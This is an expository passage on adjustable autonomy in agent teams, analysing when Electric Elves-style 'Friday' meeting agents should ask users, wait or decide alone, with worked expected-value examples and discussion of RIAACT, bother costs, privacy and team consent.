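A time limit protects Friday from waiting too long when replies are slower than it estimated. Compared with waiting indefinitely, postponing and then deciding at 3:15 loses 9.4 if Friday's estimate is right and saves 158.9 if her true mean response time is two hours. The limit is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a two-hour mean is above about 6%. Friday could also treat silence as evidence. If it starts by assuming a 5% chance that her mean today is two hours, an hour of silence raises this to 39%, and by about 4:01 further waiting is no longer worthwhile. Taking control back then would cut the loss from 161.8 to about 53.

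Friday can underestimate a user's mean reply time from its own records, because if it stops listening at 3:15, it records only the fast replies. If a user takes an hour to reply on average, the replies that arrive within 15 minutes take just over seven minutes on average. An agent that took seven minutes as her mean would wait for her after 3:15, which is worth −3.5, instead of postponing and then deciding, which is worth 43.3. To avoid this, Friday should divide its total waiting time, including time spent on unanswered questions, by the number of answers. Out of 100 questions, about 22 bring an answer and the total wait is about 1,327 minutes, which gives the correct mean of an hour.

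Learning can also change an agent's behaviour without warning. In the example, postponing stops being worthwhile when the mean response time exceeds 82 minutes. Suppose the user's last ten replies took 75 minutes on average and the next one takes three hours. The average rises to 84.5 minutes, so Friday, which has always asked her, starts deciding alone. It then gets no new replies, so its estimate stays at 84.5 even if she is back at her desk the next day. Friday could still ask occasionally to update the estimate, and could tell her before it changes its behaviour. She could also set a rule that it must ask.

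Sensors introduce further errors. For example, computer activity can mislead Friday because someone who is reading at her desk doesn't type. Suppose she is at her desk 80% of the time and leaves the keyboard idle for a quarter of that time. If the keyboard is always idle when she is away, then an idle keyboard means there is only a 50% chance that she is away. If Friday treats an idle keyboard as proof of absence, it may postpone a meeting when she is at her desk, close to the meeting room.

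*BusyBody* (2004) describes a system that uses a person's computer activity, meetings and location, the time of day, and whether it detects a conversation to predict how disruptive an interruption would be. It learns from ratings that users give when it occasionally interrupts them during a training period. Similar signals could help Friday judge where its user is, although a user reading silently would still produce no keystrokes or conversation. When the evidence is this weak, Friday should ask before it postpones, since a user at her workstation will probably answer within five minutes.

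### Two agents and one meeting

Suppose two people are missing at three o'clock, and each has a Friday agent that could postpone the meeting by 15 minutes. One postponement loses the team 10 but prevents a loss of 30 from waiting. If both agents postpone, the meeting moves to 3:30 and the team loses 20 from the changes, plus whatever harm the later start does. If neither postpones because each expects the other to, the team loses 30.

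If the two agents can't communicate and neither has priority, they do best if each postpones with a probability of 2/3. Exactly one then postpones 44% of the time, both do 44% of the time, and neither does 11% of the time. The average loss is 16.7, compared with 10 if exactly one always postpones. A message that settles which agent will postpone is therefore worth sending if it adds less than 6.7 to the loss.

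Scerri and colleagues left these interactions for future work. They suggest that an agent could avoid bothering its user if a teammate's agent is likely to postpone the meeting anyway. Similarly, an agent about to take back control might keep waiting if another agent is certain to delay the decision regardless. Either choice can make sense for one agent, but if every agent does this, none of them will act. A limit on repeated delays also has to count every postponement of the meeting, whichever agent makes it. If five Fridays could each postpone it three times, it could move 15 times without any of them exceeding its own limit.

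A joint commitment can prevent duplicate actions. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) uses one in a model for agents that work with a person against a deadline. When an agent detects a conflict between the person's decision and its own assessment, it commits the whole team to resolving the conflict, so several agents don't start separate attempts. The Fridays could treat a postponement the same way, with the first announcement committing the team to the new time. *Adjusting the Autonomy of Collections of Agents in Multiagent Systems* (Cheng, Micacchi and Cohen) instead discusses a central agent that coordinates the others' choices about autonomy. This avoids conflicting choices, but the central agent needs current information from all the others.

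Postponing one meeting can also force others to move. If some of the people in the three o'clock meeting have another at four, their Fridays may have to postpone that one too. Suppose each postponement has a change cost of 10 and an even chance of causing one more. The expected total is then two postponements, including the original, at a cost of 20. At that cost, postponing is worthwhile only if the user's mean response time is between 17 and 37 minutes. A Friday that considers one meeting at a time would count a cost of only 10 and postpone over a much wider range of response times.

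### Too many questions for one person

An agent's question can also delay the answers that other agents are waiting for. Suppose questions reach the user at random and she answers them in order, taking ten minutes each on average, with memoryless handling times. If n questions arrive per hour, the mean response time is 60/(6 − n) minutes, by a standard result for queues. The table applies the earlier example to each case.

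| Questions per hour | Mean response time (minutes) | Best strategy | Value per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Postpone, then wait | 83.1 |
| 3 | 20 | Postpone, then wait | 71.1 |
| 4 | 30 | Postpone, then wait or decide | 53.6 |
| 5 | 60 | Postpone, then decide | 43.3 |
| 5.5 | 120 | Decide now | 40 |

Suppose four decisions arise each hour, and the agents refer three of them to her. Those three are worth 71.1 each, and an agent makes the fourth alone for 40, for a total of 253. If that agent also asked her, each of the four decisions would be worth 53.6. The agent would gain 13.6, but the other three decisions would together lose about 52, and the total would drop to 214.

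A shared limit on questions would prevent this, as would a penalty for the delay each question causes to the others. Agents should also withdraw their questions once they have decided, so the user doesn't spend ten minutes on an answer nobody needs.

#### The cost of being bothered

Answering questions also bothers the user. The Electric Elves meeting model did not account for how many questions she had already received. Michael Cheng and Robin Cohen's 2005 hybrid model includes a *bother cost*, the burden an interruption places on a person. The agent subtracts this and a penalty for waiting from the expected benefit of asking.

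*Reasoning about interaction for hospital decision making* (Jung, 2010) describes two ways to involve a person under Cheng's approach. In a *full transfer of control*, the agent hands over the decision. In a *partial transfer*, it asks the person a question but still makes the decision itself. Friday might ask its user only whether she has left home, then use the answer to improve its own judgement. An agent compares strategies that combine both kinds of transfer and specify whom to approach and how long to wait.

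If an agent accounts for the bother to the user, the first questions it should drop are those that were barely worth asking. When the user takes an hour on average to respond, asking and postponing is worth only 3.3 more than deciding at once. If a first interruption subtracts 1 from that gain, a second within the hour subtracts 2 and a third subtracts 4, then Friday should ask if its question would be the first or second, but not if it would be the third. To know how many questions came before its own, Friday needs a record of questions from all agents, and keeping that record up to date requires more messages.

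Jung changed the approach for hospital emergency rooms, where the person who would make the best decision may also be very busy. The agent starts a full transfer by asking whether the person can take over the decision, and the person can say yes, say no or stay silent. A quick refusal lets the agent turn to someone else without waiting for a time limit. *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, by Cohen, Jung and colleagues, extends the reasoning from one agent and one user to a system of several agents. Jung's thesis, *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users* (2010), supports the approach with examples and simulations. Such evidence can show that the method makes sensible choices for given bother costs, but not that those costs match what hospital staff experience.

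#### Saving a person's attention for later

If questions make a person less responsive, an agent may need to save her attention for a more important decision. Suppose her answer to a minor question would be worth 10 more than the agent's own decision, and she has an 80% chance of answering in time. The expected gain from asking is 8. But if asking also lowers her chance of answering a major question later from 80% to 60%, and that answer is worth 60 more than the agent's, the expected loss is 12. Asking would lose 4 overall, so the agent should make the minor decision alone.

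*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) builds this kind of effect into the plan by adding an *interaction context* to the state of an MDP. This context represents who has the initiative, how the other party is likely to respond, and whether work is proceeding normally or recovering from a problem. As the person's engagement declines, a policy can delay an action, ask for confirmation or proceed alone. The choice depends on how each option would affect the task and her later engagement and authority.

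The result is still a standard MDP, so value iteration can solve it. But the framework covers only one person and one agent, so it does not address the competition between four agents in the queue example. Its short published account is conceptual and reports no measurements, so it provides a way to represent declining engagement but no evidence of how fast that decline is.

### How people adapt to the agents

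The Electric Elves users who came early to stop their agents from moving meetings lost time by doing so. For a user with 250 monitored meetings, arriving two minutes early each time adds up to more than eight hours. The meeting model did not penalize early arrival, so this loss would not have affected Friday's policy. A short grace period, known to everyone, might reduce the need to come early.

Users could also learn to take advantage of the agent. If silence reliably brings a postponement, someone running late has little reason to reply, because the delay mostly inconveniences her colleagues. Those colleagues may then start to arrive late themselves because they expect the meeting to move. Their own Fridays detect that they are missing and postpone more often, which confirms the expectation. The Electric Elves researchers didn't report such a cycle, but a model with fixed response times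 and habits could not predict one.

Scerri and colleagues also report that users felt they had less privacy when their agents monitored their location and continually posted it on the web. The security of private data, such as the credit card numbers used to order lunch, was another concern.

Even without a web page, a notice about lateness can reveal where someone is. Colleagues who read at 3:00 that the user will arrive at 3:25 can work out roughly how far away she is. If they know that Friday postpones meetings only when its user is out of the building, a postponement reveals that she is out. A series of five-minute postponements lets them follow her journey. Friday could reveal less by announcing only the new start time and by moving meetings in steps of 15 minutes. But this would make the warnings less useful to colleagues, so users should be able to choose how much their agents disclose.

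### Who agreed to the delay?

A postponement can benefit the team while harming most of its members. At a mean response time of an hour, postponing and then deciding raises the expected quality of the decision by 13.3 and has a change cost of 10. If the improvement benefits only the absent user, she gains 13.3 and her colleagues lose 10. Friday postpones because the total is positive. The total also doesn't show how the loss is divided among the colleagues, one of whom may lose two minutes while another misses a train.

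Scerri and colleagues say that an agent requests a coordination change, but in their MDP the change always takes effect immediately and no teammate can refuse it. Asking everyone for consent would be fairer, but it could recreate the original problem of waiting for people to reply. If five colleagues each took five minutes on average to reply, the agent would wait an average of 11.4 minutes for the last answer, which would use up most of the extra time it was trying to gain.

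The team can instead agree on the terms beforehand. For example, members might let any agent move a meeting once, by up to 15 minutes, if it gives notice before the start. Anyone with a fixed commitment afterwards could mark the meeting as unmovable. Friday could then act at once within the agreed limits.

Another option is a *levelled commitment*, which a party may leave in return for a penalty fixed in advance. If the penalty is too low, it can encourage postponements that hurt the team. Suppose Friday owes its colleagues 2 for a postponement that leaves them 10 worse off. At a mean response time of 200 minutes, Friday would calculate a gain of 2.3 from postponing, although the team would lose 5.7. A penalty of 10 would make Friday's calculation match the team's. If the penalty were far above the harm to its colleagues, Friday would keep to the original time even when everyone would prefer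 to move it.

Instead of fining a user whose agent often postpones, a team could give less weight to her preferred times. The agent would then have to weigh a new opportunity against her future standing in the group. However, she would be penalized for her agent's mistakes, including those caused by a faulty sensor, so a fair system would let her see and contest her agent's record.

### Acting at the wrong moment

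An agent can choose the right action but take it too late. An MDP with fixed time steps lets the agent act only at the end of each step. If the steps are five minutes long and the user's situation changes at a random moment, Friday reacts two and a half minutes late on average. During a meeting delay, that reduces the reward by 5, half the penalty for a postponement. Shorter steps reduce the loss but make the model larger.

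RIAACT avoids this trade-off by treating time as continuous. It uses a time-dependent MDP, ⟨S, A, P, D, R⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and P gives the probabilities of moving between states. D is the probability distribution for how long each action takes, not a coordination change as elsewhere in this section. The reward, R, depends on when the action finishes. For each state, the planner calculates a curve for every action showing its expected value at each moment before the deadline. The agent takes the action whose curve is highest, so its choice changes where the top two curves cross.

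In one example from Schurr and colleagues, a person takes about three seconds to decide and an agent takes about half a second, but the person's decision is better on average. If the person has control, the policy lets them decide when more than 3.6 seconds remain and otherwise transfers control to the agent. A planner that works in five-second steps could not place the switch at 3.6 seconds.

#### When the answer arrives after the decision

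Suppose Friday gives up waiting for its user's reply at 3:15 and announces that she won't attend. At 3:18 she replies that she is parking the car. A strategy such as HDA ends when the agent decides, so it has no step for dealing with her reply. If Friday ignores it, the team loses the better answer. If Friday reverses the announcement, colleagues who have just reorganised the meeting must reorganise it again.

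RIAACT represents such disagreements explicitly. After a person or an agent makes a decision, the model has separate states for whether the other side agrees or disagrees. If the other side disagrees, the team can *execute* the decision anyway or first try to *resolve* the disagreement. Resolving it takes an uncertain amount of time, and the team earns nothing if it misses the deadline.

In the same example, an agent's decision earns 6 if the person agrees and 5 if not, so trying to reach agreement is worthwhile only if the team has more than about a five-in-six chance of finishing in time. Reaching agreement takes nine seconds on average, with a standard deviation of five, and the policy is to attempt it only if at least 14.8 seconds remain. The corresponding rewards for the person's decisions appear to be swapped in the paper, which lists 6 for agreement and 7.5 for disagreement but says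 that reaching agreement leads to higher rewards.

In the 2008 model, an agent that starts to resolve a disagreement can't stop halfway, so a slow discussion may use up all the time before the deadline. A 2009 version of RIAACT adds actions that the agent can interrupt. The agent can start a discussion with less time left, because it can stop just before the deadline and carry out the original decision. In the meeting example, Friday could try to reach its user until 3:14 and still announce something at 3:15.

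RIAACT also drops the assumption that the person is always right. Schurr and colleagues point out that in earlier work, human advice sometimes made agent teams perform worse, because a person who sees the whole problem may lack accurate local information. If the user's decision is worth only 50 and Friday's is worth 40, a postponement that loses 10 in value can't be worthwhile as a way to get her answer, however quickly she replies. RIAACT helps a team use the available time well, but none of its actions moves the deadline. A designer would have to add a coordination change before an agent could use RIAACT to buy more time.

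Scerri and colleagues suggest letting the agent make a decision that the user can later reverse, as a different remedy for late answers. Friday could announce at 3:00 that the meeting will start without her, but let her overturn this until 3:10. Her colleagues would get an answer immediately, but they could not fully rely on it until 3:10, so this works best for decisions that are easy to undo, such as the order of the agenda, and poorly for sending everyone home.
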